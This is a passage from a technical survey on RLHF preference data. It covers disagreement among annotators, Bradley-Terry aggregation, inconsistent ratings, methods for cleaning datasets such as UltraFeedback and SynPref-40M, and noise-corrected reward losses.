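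Preferences varied widely within each country but hardly differed between countries, so a separate model for each country would do little to accommodate them. In English, all 21 models the researchers tested leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values, and their range covered only 41% of participants' scores.

The 41% probably overstates the mismatch. It leaves out every case in which a participant chose the ordinary Llama answer, which happened 61% of the time in the US and 35% in India. Without those cases, a typical American's position on each scale is based on only about three choices. If people picked at random among the other three answers, 37% would score in the bottom third of a scale after three choices.

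A training experiment gives better evidence that similar answers are a problem. Zhang and colleagues took the opening prompts from PRISM and replaced the participants' ratings with labels from GPT-4o, which chose the answer that best expressed a particular value. They then trained a small Llama model on the pairs with DPO. The table shows how often GPT-4o judged that the trained model expressed the value better than the untrained one, for each source of training answers. A result of 50% means the model learned nothing about the value.

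| Value to learn | One model, sampled four times | PRISM's original answers from 21 models | One model, asked for four different answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

For the last column, the researchers asked Llama to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because each answer makes similar ones less likely. On the survey's prompts, it raised the share of sets with at least one traditional answer from 15% to 60%. Using 21 models instead of one helped much less. GPT-4o both labelled the data and judged the results, so the experiment shows that varied answers make a value easier to learn, but not how well a model would learn it from real annotators' choices.

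The researchers then used this method to collect Community Alignment. They told annotators to rely only on their own opinions and paid them between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on country and education.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Annotators | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Task | Rate each answer on a slider | Pick the best of four answers |
| Sets of answers judged | 27,172 | 233,319 |
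| Median sets per annotator | 19 | 67 |
| Sets not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Prompts judged by at least ten people | None | 2,582 |

The shared prompts let researchers separate differences between people from differences between questions. Annotators also explained 44% of their choices. The sample is less representative than the survey's. In India 69% of the annotators were men, people over 55 struggled with the software, and everyone needed some English to follow the instructions. A subset of 2,215 annotators is roughly balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but not by education.

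Asking for diverse values could also produce answers that few people want. The ordinary answer was popular in the survey, which is a good reason to keep it among the options, but Community Alignment includes it only in the first turn of each conversation.

### One reward model for two groups

Even if a dataset records the disagreement, an ordinary reward model gives each answer only one score. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers in the order A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Nobody makes mistakes, and the developer collects the same number of comparisons for each pair. The table shows the recorded choices and the predictions of the Bradley-Terry model that fits them best.

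| Comparison | Recorded | Predicted by Bradley-Terry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A beats B | 60% | 42% |
| A beats C | 60% | 78% |
| B beats C | 100% | 82% |

The best-fitting scores are 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. Although 60% of annotators like A best, B comes first because it wins 70% of its comparisons and A wins 60%. More data would not change this order. B leads because it always beats C, and A would come first if C were removed.

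The result also depends on how many comparisons of each pair the developer collects, even if the annotators' preferences stay the same. If comparisons of A with B were exactly twice as common as each of the other two kinds, A and B would get the same score. If they were even more common, A would lead.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves the general rule that Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count, given unlimited data, equally sampled pairs and a reward model that can assign any scores. In the paper's version of this old voting rule, an answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating the other answers.

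B is a defensible choice here, since nobody ranks it last, while 40% rank A last. But voters can gain by lying in a Borda count. If the 60% falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's share of wins would fall from 70% to 40%, and A would come first. Annotators who know how a developer uses their choices could do the same.

Whitfill and Slocum's objection, that comparisons leave out how much a difference matters, is more serious when a minority has the most at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students applying to American colleges. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which saves the majority a little time but may leave a poorer student without a place at college. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove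 that no method can always recover the average benefit of each answer from comparisons alone. PRISM's sliders record some of this information, but as with other scores, people use the scale differently.

### Scores with a spread and personal models

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose giving each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one. In one version, the reward model estimates an average μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer, and

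P(A beats B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²)),

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. A wide spread means that something the reward model can't see, such as the annotator's identity, affects how people judge the answer. In the example above, A should have a wide spread, because it is one group's favourite and the other's last choice.

They tested the idea on HH-RLHF, where the hidden factor was whether an annotator had judged helpfulness or harmlessness. When they trained on helpfulness data alone, the answers themselves explained 0.89 of the variation in scores, and when they trained on harmlessness data alone, 0.77. The share fell to 0.53 when they trained on both without labelling which was which, so the method had detected the conflict.

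The spread can also be used to make a model more cautious. The researchers collected prompts designed to trick chatbots into harmful answers. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one on 25% of them. For a version that estimated a probability for each of several possible scores, the figure was 32% when they used its average score and 13% when they used the score at the bottom 1% of each answer's range. Its accuracy on helpfulness was only two points below the ordinary model's. Using the bottom 1% score penalises any answer that some annotators strongly dislike. It would favour B in the example, so the 60% would still not get their first choice.

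Separate reward models could satisfy both groups by putting A first for the 60% and B first for the 40%. But a developer must know each user's group, and nationality seems to be a poor guide. A separate model for each person avoids the need for groups but requires enough choices from that person, which is why Community Alignment collected so many per annotator. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found that even leading reward models struggled to predict individual preferences.

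*Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) finds that personalised methods predict people's annotations better when their opinions are popular, and finds no significant benefit from having more annotations from each person. A person who often disagrees with others may have unusual tastes that the method has failed to learn, or may have no settled tastes.

### Responses that may not express a preference

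Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should rule out the second possibility before they try to represent everyone's preferences. They ask whether each person's own judgments are consistent, while the six sources of unreliability in Anthropic's data explain why people disagree with each other. They distinguish four kinds of response. The table gives examples in which one PRISM participant gave the same answer different scores, and each kind's share of 44 such cases.

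| Kind of response | Example | Share | Recommended treatment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-attitude: the person has no preference | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scored 10, 50 and 100 | 57% | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference: the person forms a view on the spot | A neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | 32% | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
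| Measurement artefact: the task or the reading went wrong | An answer that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | 9% | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference, which may still be unsettled | An answer agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | 2% | Use it for training |

They propose four tests of consistency. Annotators can judge the same item again later, judge a reworded version of it, or compare the same two answers in the opposite order. Researchers can also check whether a person's judgements of related items contradict each other. None of these tests would detect someone who consistently interprets "helpful" differently from how the developer intended.

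In PRISM, the researchers found 683 cases in which the same person had rated answers to nearly identical prompts, and the scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of them. But in 71 of those 136, the texts were not the same, so the person may have had good reason to score them differently. The table covers the 44 cases in which the prompt, answer and model were all identical. Since the researchers classified only inconsistent ratings, the 57% doesn't measure how common non-attitudes are in the whole dataset.

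The same answer can reasonably get a different score when shown alongside different alternatives. If someone scores everything 20 points lower on a bad day, their ratings are inconsistent, but the preference pairs built from them stay the same.

Ghafouri and colleagues also used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. For three pairs of prompts that one researcher judged equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls while "ignoring alarms", and 0 to a similar request in different words. Some of the differences in wording could matter to a careful reader.

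### What filtering removes

They found that removing the less consistent half of the annotators changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. To measure consistency, they sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and compared how much each person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied within random selections of that person's ratings. They did not use repeated or reworded items.

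Careful judgement can look like inconsistency on this measure. Someone who gives 10 to a question about how schools record grades and 90 to a request for a stranger's medical records appears less consistent on the theme of privacy than someone who gives both 80.

Any selection of annotators will also change some close verdicts. In simulations with five annotators per prompt, using only the more consistent half of annotators changed 17 verdicts, and using only the less consistent half changed 11. The researchers don't report a comparison with a randomly chosen half, which would show how many changes to expect by chance.

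The filter does favour stricter ratings, however, because the more consistent half rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the results towards permissiveness. But the people they would remove may sincerely hold more permissive views and draw finer distinctions. Age, gender, ethnicity and politics were weak predictors of inconsistency, so the filter probably wouldn't exclude a demographic group from this dataset, though it could still exclude a point of view. The researchers acknowledge that it is an open question whether the filter would improve a reward model.

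Inconsistency can also come from a weak but real preference. In the earlier worked example, an annotator chooses the better answer 69% of the time. If one person's repeated choices follow the same odds, they will contradict themselves on 2 × 0.69 × 0.31, or 43%, of repeated comparisons. Someone with no preference will do so on 50%. Telling the two apart reliably would take nearly 400 repeats, whereas Ghafouri and colleagues recommend 15 to 20 per annotator. They accept that training on weak preferences can be reasonable, so they disagree with ordinary practice partly about how many responses fall short of even a weak preference.

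*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) tests what happens when developers discard disagreement, comparing several ways of combining ratings to train a model to be less toxic. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than using the majority's verdict, and six times as much as using only unanimous cases. The researchers conclude that disagreement carries useful information. But averaging the ratings worked almost as well as keeping them all, so much of the benefit may come from recording how divided people were rather than who disagreed. Unanimous cases are also rarer, so using only those would leave less data to train on.

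*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and treats disagreement as a sign of error. It assumes that each comparison has a hidden true preference. Its algorithm estimates that preference along with each annotator's reliability, then gives disputed pairs less weight in training, a milder step than removing them. Like Cai and Li's filter, the algorithm could penalise unusual tastes. In the example with two groups, it would probably rate the 40% as unreliable.

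Consistency tests are safer when developers use them to remove questions instead of people. If hardly any annotators rate a greeting the same way twice, dropping greetings for everyone removes noise without removing anyone's point of view. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% to 8% of items would add 5% to 10% to the cost of a dataset. They also recommend an "unsure" option, so that annotators without a preference don't have to invent one.

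## Cleaning preference data: UltraFeedback, SynPref-40M and a test of 13 methods

Developers have to plan consistency tests before they collect a dataset. Someone who downloads a finished dataset has only its labels, and in many public datasets a language model chose them. Researchers have therefore developed ways to find bad labels afterwards and remove them, reverse them or train despite them. Most of these methods use other models to check the labels, so it is hard to tell whether the data is cleaner.

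### UltraFeedback and its repairs

UltraFeedback, from 2023, is the best-known preference dataset labeled by a model. Its creators gathered about 64,000 prompts from existing collections and had four language models from a pool of 17 answer each one. *Clean First, Align Later* describes how GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. GPT-4 also gave each answer a written critique and an overall score out of 10.

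Developers usually turn these ratings into preference pairs by labelling the highest-scoring answer "chosen" and a random one of the other three "rejected". If the four answers score 9, 8, 8 and 3, the pair is twice as likely to be 9 against 8 as 9 against 3.

The first widely used set of pairs relied on the overall score to pick winners. In late 2023, staff at Argilla, a company that makes annotation software, noticed that some answers had a score of 10 but a scathing critique. UltraFeedback's creators then reported that 2,628 answers, about 1% of the total, had a 10 and that many of them should have had a 1. An answer with a 10 nearly always wins, so the error could make one of the worst answers the winner in up to 4% of the pairs. Argilla's own version used the average of the four ratings instead, and UltraFeedback's creators later corrected the overall scores.

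A second problem was that some prompts came from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, so a model trained on UltraFeedback was trained on questions from the test. Argilla and the Allen Institute for AI both released versions without these prompts.

These repairs did not correct GPT-4's own mistakes. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) scored the pairs in five public datasets with an independent reward model. In four of the datasets, including UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, the model scored the rejected answer higher in 20% to 30% of the pairs. In some of these pairs, the answers are nearly identical, so either label would be reasonable.

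### A smaller mixture from five datasets

Djuhera and colleagues used these scores to build UltraMix, a selection from all five datasets. The best of the five was TuluDPO, a general-purpose collection of about 270,000 pairs from the Allen Institute for AI. The researchers had a Llama model judge the quality and difficulty of every prompt. They kept a pair only if the prompt was good or excellent and not very easy, the reward model agreed with the label, and the chosen answer's score was not in the bottom quarter for its dataset. From the fifth dataset, which contains only code, they kept just the top 20%, so that programming would not dominate. They also removed duplicates, since TuluDPO already includes much of UltraFeedback.

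This first version did slightly better than TuluDPO on average, but worse on programming and on following precise instructions. The strict filters had removed too many useful examples. The researchers therefore added 17,000 pairs on mathematics and code, requiring only that the reward model agree with the label. They then added 3,000 pairs with mediocre prompts but high-scoring answers, mostly requests for information. The table gives the average score on 14 standard tests after DPO training.

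| Training data | Pairs | Llama, 8 billion parameters | Qwen, 7 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| TuluDPO | About 270,000 | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| UltraMix, first version | 170,000 | 54.2 | 60.5 |
| With more mathematics and code | 187,000 | 55.4 | 61.6 |
| Final UltraMix | 190,000 | 56.0 | 62.1 |

The final mixture is 30% smaller than TuluDPO and beat it on all eight models the researchers tried, by 1.1 to 2.5 points. However, they chose the additional pairs after seeing which tests the first version did badly on, then evaluated the result on the same tests. The Llama model's largest gain was on TruthfulQA, where any mixture containing UltraFeedback needs a careful check for overlap. Without that test, its average gain over TuluDPO is still 1.7 points, down from 2.1.

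In further tests, Djuhera and colleagues found that filtering by prompt quality, task type and reward together worked better than filtering by any one of them alone, so disagreement with a reward model was not a sufficient filter by itself.

### SynPref-40M: people guide the filter

UltraMix's filters used only models. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built a filter around human labels and applied it to SynPref-40M, a collection of 40 million pairs from over 40 public sources. They also presented the work in 2026 as *Human-AI Curation Synergy*. Language models wrote prompts or answers in more than 99% of the pairs.

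Without cleaning, more data did not help. A reward model trained on all the popular public datasets together averaged 68.9 on seven tests, slightly less than one trained on the best single dataset (69.4). UltraFeedback alone gave 68.8, HelpSteer3 68.2, HelpSteer2 63.6 and 100,000 Arena votes 61.7, but the Arena votes were the best single source for predicting other Arena votes. These scores reflect the sizes of the datasets as well as their quality.

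The cleaning had two stages. The first ran for eight rounds and covered fewer than a million pairs. For each pair, language models noted the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, and what the user wanted, and wrote a guideline for judging the pair. Annotators used these notes to label some of the pairs, producing what the researchers call gold labels. They had to look up factual claims in a search engine and have a model run any code. They could also consult advanced chatbots, but had to make the final decision themselves. Fewer than 20 people, including some of the researchers, produced 2,000 to 3,000 gold labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. Each label cost between 10 and 70 cents.

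Next, the researchers trained a reward model on pairs that language models had labelled, and tested it on the gold labels. For each gold pair, they calculated p, the probability that the reward model gave to the annotators' choice. If p was 0.5 or less, they retrieved the eight most similar pairs from the unchecked data. Otherwise they retrieved 8 × (1 − p), rounded up. For example, they retrieved four pairs when p was 0.6 and one when it was 0.95. Most of the new labels therefore went to the kinds of question on which the reward model was weakest.

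Several language models then labelled the retrieved pairs. Their prompt included up to eight similar pairs as examples, with the gold labels people had given them. Each model judged a pair several times. The researchers combined each model's answers into one verdict, then combined the verdicts of the different models. The new labels went into the training data for the next round.

The second stage applied the filter to the remaining tens of millions of pairs without further human work. It used the best reward model from the first stage and another trained only on gold labels. A pair stayed in the dataset if its original label matched the choices of both models. If the label did not match the first-stage model's choice, language models judged the pair, and it stayed if their choice and the gold-trained model's choice both matched the label. This left 26 million pairs.

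| Reward model | Parameters | Average of seven tests | Arena votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INF-ORM, the best earlier open model | 70 billion | 73.8 | 64.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 1.7 billion | 75.2 | 67.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 8 billion | 85.8 | 77.3 |
| The same, with rejected pairs reversed and added | 8 billion | 88.6 | 79.8 |

The researchers removed training pairs that shared 13 consecutive words or word pieces with a test prompt, and a stricter search later found no further overlap. In RLHF, a small Llama model averaged 40.9 on four conversation tests when trained with the 8-billion-parameter reward model, compared with 34.4 when trained with an earlier, much larger reward model from the same company.

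Such results are possible with far fewer than 26 million pairs. In a preliminary run, the 8-billion-parameter model outperformed the best earlier open model after training on about 290,000 cleaned pairs. By contrast, adding 12 million uncleaned pairs brought no improvement over the small initial dataset.

### How much the people contributed

Liu and colleagues repeated the first stage without human guidance, using only language models and the reward model to filter the same data. After eight rounds, the average test scores were:

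| Filter | Suspect pairs removed | Suspect pairs reversed and added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With human guidance | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| Without human guidance | 74.2 | 74.5 |

Training on the unfiltered data gave 72.2. The researchers put the human contribution at eight to nine points, the difference in the second column. If the filter only removes pairs, the difference is about five points. Either way, the human labels contributed more than filtering by models alone.

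But much of the value came from people working with tools. In a separate test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the reward model by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had the notes written by language models, and 3.2 points when they had search engines and chatbots as well. The researchers gave each method a different set of pairs, and these sets had already produced scores up to 0.6 points apart, so the 0.4-point gain could be due to chance.

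Different combinations of people and models also labelled the gold pairs again. On objective questions, language models alone matched the gold labels 75% of the time, people without AI tools 81%, and language models shown similar examples labelled by people 93%. On subjective questions the figures were 63%, 76% and 84%. The gold labels came from annotators who had used AI tools, so a method that combines human and AI judgement was likely to match them best even if it was no more accurate than people.

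The procedure also favours questions on which people agree. Annotators gave priority to objective and uncontroversial pairs, discarded those they couldn't decide, and followed the guideline for each pair instead of their own taste. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this may leave out minority preferences. PRISM's designers wanted to record the disagreements that this filter tends to remove.

### Thirteen ways to clean a dataset

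The SynPref-40M tests compare versions of one procedure. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li compared 13 existing methods in a common test, PrefCleanBench. Some of the 13 differ only in whether they remove a suspect pair or flip it by swapping the chosen and rejected answers.

| Basis | Which pairs count as suspect | Versions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI judge | Pairs in which GPT-4o scores the rejected answer higher | Remove, flip |
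| Reward gap | The 10% to 40% of pairs with the lowest gap between chosen and rejected, according to eight reward models trained on the same dataset | Remove, flip |
| Reward-model vote | Pairs in which most, or all, of six public reward models prefer the rejected answer | Remove or flip, for each voting rule |
| Prompt tags | All pairs except those with the 6,000 most complex, or most varied, prompts | Remove |
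| Predictability of the chosen answer | Pairs in which the prompt makes the chosen answer very easy to predict, or doesn't help to predict it | Remove |
| Difference in predictability | Pairs that score lowest when the chosen answer's predictability is compared with the rejected answer's | Remove, flip |

The prompt tags and the measures of predictability are meant to identify pairs the model is likely to learn from, not to judge which answer is better. They are based on the theory that a good prompt matters as much as a correct label.

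Yeh and Li applied each method to HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 and PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset labeled by people and AI. On each cleaned dataset, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, first to imitate the chosen answers and then with DPO. A reward model not used in the cleaning scored the trained model's answers. The table gives the average scores for the main methods.

| Cleaning method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
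| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Reward gap, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Reward gap, flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Unanimous vote, remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Unanimous vote, flip | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
| Majority vote, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
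| Majority vote, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Most complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Removing the pairs whose labels contradicted most of the six reward models gave the highest average on all four datasets. Five methods were tested in two versions, one removing pairs and the other flipping their labels. Removing did better in 16 of the 20 comparisons across the datasets.

The majority vote of six reward models probably beat GPT-4o because of the pairs with two bad answers. Yeh and Li read HH-RLHF pairs on which the two methods disagreed and found that the answers were usually similar in quality. If both were harmful, GPT-4o still had to score one higher, so it had about an even chance of confirming the label and keeping the pair. The reward models tended to split their votes on such pairs, which made removal more likely.

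The benefit was less reliable on the datasets that started out better. Yeh and Li repeated the majority-vote removal with four language models besides the first Llama model. Removal raised the average score for all five models on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, but for only three on UltraFeedback and two on HelpSteer2. Nvidia had already filtered HelpSteer2 heavily, which left less for another filter to improve.

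### Models as cleaners and graders

Yeh and Li graded with a separate reward model to avoid favouring the six that voted, but it was not fully independent of them. According to Liu and colleagues, who built one of the six, the grader and several of the other five are derived from their team's earlier models or training data. If these models favour the same style, cleaning by their vote will produce answers that the grader also scores highly, whether or not people would prefer them.

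The gain on UltraFeedback, from 4.11 to 4.25, depends on which reward model does the scoring. A second reward model scored the original dataset above all 13 cleaned versions, though the majority-vote version was close behind, at 0.560 against 0.563. A third, like the first, scored the majority-vote version above the original. On the other three datasets, all three reward models scored the majority-vote version above the original.

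GPT-4o both cleaned data and graded the results. Yeh and Li had it compare answers to 200 test prompts from models trained on the cleaned data and on the original data, and report how often the model trained on cleaned data won or tied. Being the grader doesn't seem to have helped GPT-4o's own cleaning method much. On HH-RLHF, the model trained without the pairs GPT-4o disputed won or tied only 49% of the time, compared with 71% for the majority vote.

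These percentages are easy to misread because they include ties. If two equally good models tie on a fifth of the prompts, each wins 40% of the time and wins or ties 60% of the time. On UltraFeedback, all 13 methods reached at least 58%, but only three raised the average reward. Yeh and Li checked GPT-4o against human judgement on 50 HH-RLHF prompts and describe the agreement as high, but they checked only one dataset and one cleaning method.

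Another result suggests that some of the scores are unstable. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the pairs that all six reward models dispute lowered the average score from 6.32 to 3.27. Removing every pair that most of them dispute, which includes the first group and many more, raised it to 8.48. Changes in label quality can hardly explain both results. Repeated training runs would show how much the scores vary by chance, which matters most for small differences like the one on UltraFeedback.

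Some of the benefit may also come from training on less data. Keeping only the 6,000 most complex prompts discarded about 96% of HH-RLHF without checking any labels, yet the score rose from 6.00 to 6.72. Comparing each method with random removal would show how much of its improvement comes from its choice of pairs.

PrefCleanBench can show that a model trained on cleaned data scores higher, but not how many bad labels a method found or how many good ones it removed, because none of the four datasets has true labels. Yeh and Li propose building a test set in which people have verified some of the labels.

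### Removing or flipping

Removing suspect pairs worked better than flipping their labels, even though flipping a wrong label would preserve the pair's useful information. Yeh and Li explain that many suspect labels are not simple mistakes. In HelpSteer2, they read 50 pairs that the majority vote had flagged and 50 that it had kept. The flagged pairs often had poor prompts, such as a greeting or a request for product descriptions without any information about the products. Flipping doesn't improve such a pair, and some of the flagged labels were correct to begin with.

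SynPref-40M shows that flipping labels can work if the filter is good enough. Liu and colleagues asked people to judge samples of the pairs that their two reward models had kept or flipped. People agreed with 86% of the labels on kept pairs and 92% of those on flipped pairs. With two of the team's older reward models, the figures were 71% and 60%.

Flipped labels are much more useful when 92% of them are right than when 60% are. Random errors at a rate of e shrink preferences by a factor of 1 − 2e, so a noisy comparison of a close pair carries only about (1 − 2e)² as much information as a clean one. If 92% of the flipped labels are right, e is 8% and each pair carries about 0.84², or 71%, as much information as a clean pair. If only 60% are right, the figure is about 4%, so a developer gains almost nothing by keeping the pairs and may do harm if the errors follow a pattern. This fits the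 earlier test of human guidance, in which adding the flipped pairs gained four points with guidance and 0.3 without.

Both treatments can also make preferences look stronger than they are. Suppose people choose the better answer in a certain kind of pair 69% of the time, and a filter has the true scores. Out of 100 such comparisons, it will flag the 31 in which people chose the worse answer. Removing them leaves the better answer with 69 wins and no losses, and flipping them gives it 100 wins and no losses. Either way, the model learns that a mild preference is unanimous, even if all 31 people meant what they chose.

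### Correcting the loss instead

A noise-tolerant loss keeps every pair and changes how the model learns from it. The basic version assumes that each label had the same known chance e of flipping. Let L(A over B) be the ordinary loss when the label favours A, and L(B over A) the loss when it favours B. The aim is to find corrected losses, C, that equal the clean loss on average, despite the flips. If A is the true choice, the dataset shows A with probability 1 − e and B with probability e, so

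(1−e) C(A over B) + e C(B over A) = L(A over B).

If B is the true choice, the same reasoning gives

e C(A over B) + (1−e) C(B over A) = L(B over A).

Multiplying the first equation by 1 − e and the second by e, and then subtracting, eliminates C(B over A). The factor left in front of C(A over B) is (1−e)² − e², which equals 1 − 2e. Writing A as the chosen answer, the corrected loss is

((1−e) L(chosen over rejected) − e L(rejected over chosen)) / (1−2e).

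In the earlier worked example, answer A's score was 0.8 higher than B's, so the loss was 0.37 for a label favouring A and 1.17 for one favouring B. With e at 20%, the corrected losses are 0.10 and 1.44. If A is the true choice, 80% of labels will have a loss of 0.10 and 20% will have a loss of 1.44. The average is 0.37, the same as the loss without flips.

The correction makes the effect of each label larger and less predictable, because the two possible losses are now 1.33 apart instead of 0.8. The corrected loss can also fall below zero. If the gap between the scores grows to 4, a label that agrees with them gives a loss of −1.3, and the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. With many labels for each pair, the flipped ones would counteract this. Most datasets have only one label per pair, so a large model can lower its loss without limit by memorising the labels.

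*Provably Robust DPO* uses this form of correction, and Yeh and Li included its loss in their tests. On uncleaned data, it scored below ordinary DPO on all four datasets (4.24 against 6.00 on HH-RLHF). Removing pairs by majority vote raised its scores on every dataset, to 5.39 on HH-RLHF, but they stayed below ordinary DPO's scores on uncleaned data. So the corrected loss was not a substitute for cleaning. The tests don't show how well it would do with an accurate estimate of e for each dataset.

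### When the noise is uneven

A single e is rarely realistic, because people make more mistakes on difficult pairs. Suppose labels flip 5% of the time on easy pairs and 35% of the time on hard ones, and the two kinds are equally common, so the average is 20%. If 90% of people truly prefer one answer in each pair, 86% of labels will favor it on the easy pairs and 62% on the hard ones. Correcting both with an e of 20% turns these into 110% and 70%. The correction is too weak for the hard pairs and too strong for the easy ones, where no finite gap in scores can match the result.

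Errors that favour one kind of answer are worse. In the earlier example, a bias towards longer answers turned a fifth of the votes for A, the better answer, into votes for B, which cut A's share from 60% to 48%. Subtracting e and dividing by 1 − 2e still leaves B ahead, because for any e below one half this correction can't move a share from below one half to above it.

A correction with two flip rates can restore the order. Let μ be the chance that a true vote for A becomes a vote for B, and ν the chance of the reverse. The true share is then

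(recorded share − ν) / (1 − μ − ν).

Here μ is 20% and ν is zero, which gives 0.48/0.8, or 60%. When both rates equal e, the formula is the same as before.

*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates two such rates for every answer. It uses good-or-bad labels on single answers, as in thumbs-up data, so μ is the chance that a good answer is labelled bad and ν is the chance that a bad answer is labelled good. Noisy labels alone generally can't determine these rates, so the method also needs a small set of clean labels.

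A small neural network first estimates the two rates for each answer, and the formula above converts each noisy label into an estimate of the true one. The method then compares these estimates with the clean labels using optimal transport, a technique for matching two sets of points so that the total difference between matched points is as small as possible. Here, the difference is small if the two answers are similar in meaning and their labels agree. Training adjusts the estimated rates to minimize the total difference. Finally, the method trains the reward model on all the noisy labels, with a loss corrected using each answer's own two rates.

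SelectiveRM, an earlier method from Pan and colleagues, needs no clean labels. It uses optimal transport to match the recorded labels with the reward model's predictions for similar answers, but matches only a fixed share of the data. The labels that conflict most with these predictions stay unmatched and don't affect that update. The method worked best when the matched share was roughly the share of correct labels, or 80% if a fifth of the labels are wrong. This is a form of removal, except that the method chooses again at every update which labels to leave out.

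*CleanRM* compares both methods on three datasets with artificial noise that varies from answer to answer. The table gives R², which is 1 if the reward model predicts the true labels perfectly and 0 if it does no better than always predicting their average.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Corrected loss with a single flip rate | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
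| SelectiveRM | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

Using a single error rate for all answers achieved between a quarter and just over half of CleanRM's improvement, depending on the dataset. That rate was also the same for both kinds of error, so the comparison doesn't show whether CleanRM gained more from having separate rates for each answer or for each kind of error. CleanRM's advantage over SelectiveRM is modest, considering that CleanRM had clean labels for 5% of the training data.

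The improvement carried over to RLHF. Replacing an uncorrected reward model with CleanRM's raised a small Qwen model's HarmBench safety score from 0.67 to 0.79. But the researchers generated the noise from another reward model's predictions, which probably made it easier to learn than real annotators' mistakes. They also treated the original ratings as correct, so a "clean" label on UltraFeedback is just GPT-4's rating. Neither method was extended to preference pairs in these experiments.

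Neither method corrects a bias that everyone shares. SelectiveRM assumes that wrong labels differ from the labels on similar answers. If most annotators consistently prefer long answers, it will leave out the labels of the few who don't. CleanRM could correct this bias, but only if the people who supply its clean labels don't share it.

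## How data quality limits what a model can learn

Even perfectly cleaned preference data would limit what a model can learn. The pairs may compare answers unlike the ones the model now writes, annotators may have approved mistakes they could not have noticed, and training can push a model towards answers that its reward model scores too highly. Wrong labels are the easiest problem to study, because researchers can add them on purpose.

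### Adding wrong labels on purpose

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, used a large reward model as the annotator, so they knew the correct label for every pair. They made a chosen share of the labels wrong and trained a small language model on the pairs with DPO. They then used the reward model to measure the win rate, which is how often the trained model's answers beat those it gave before DPO. Below 30% wrong labels, each further ten percentage points of wrong labels lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still won more than half of the comparisons with 45% of the labels wrong, but it lost more than half when the labels were completely random.

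That model, T5-Large, is long out of date, but the shape of the curve follows from the (1 − 2e)² rule for the information left in a noisy comparison of a close pair.

| Labels flipped | Noisy comparisons equal to one clean comparison |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.6 |
| 20% | 2.8 |
| 30% | 6.3 |
| 40% | 25 |
| 45% | 100 |

A dataset of 300,000 pairs with 30% of its labels flipped is therefore worth about 48,000 clean pairs, which is still plenty, but with 45% flipped it is worth only 3,000.

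Gao, Alon and Metzler tested three kinds of noise in preference labels: purely random flips, flips that were more common between answers with similar scores, and labels from a reward model with random errors in its scores. At the same noise rate, all three were about equally harmful. They didn't test systematic error.

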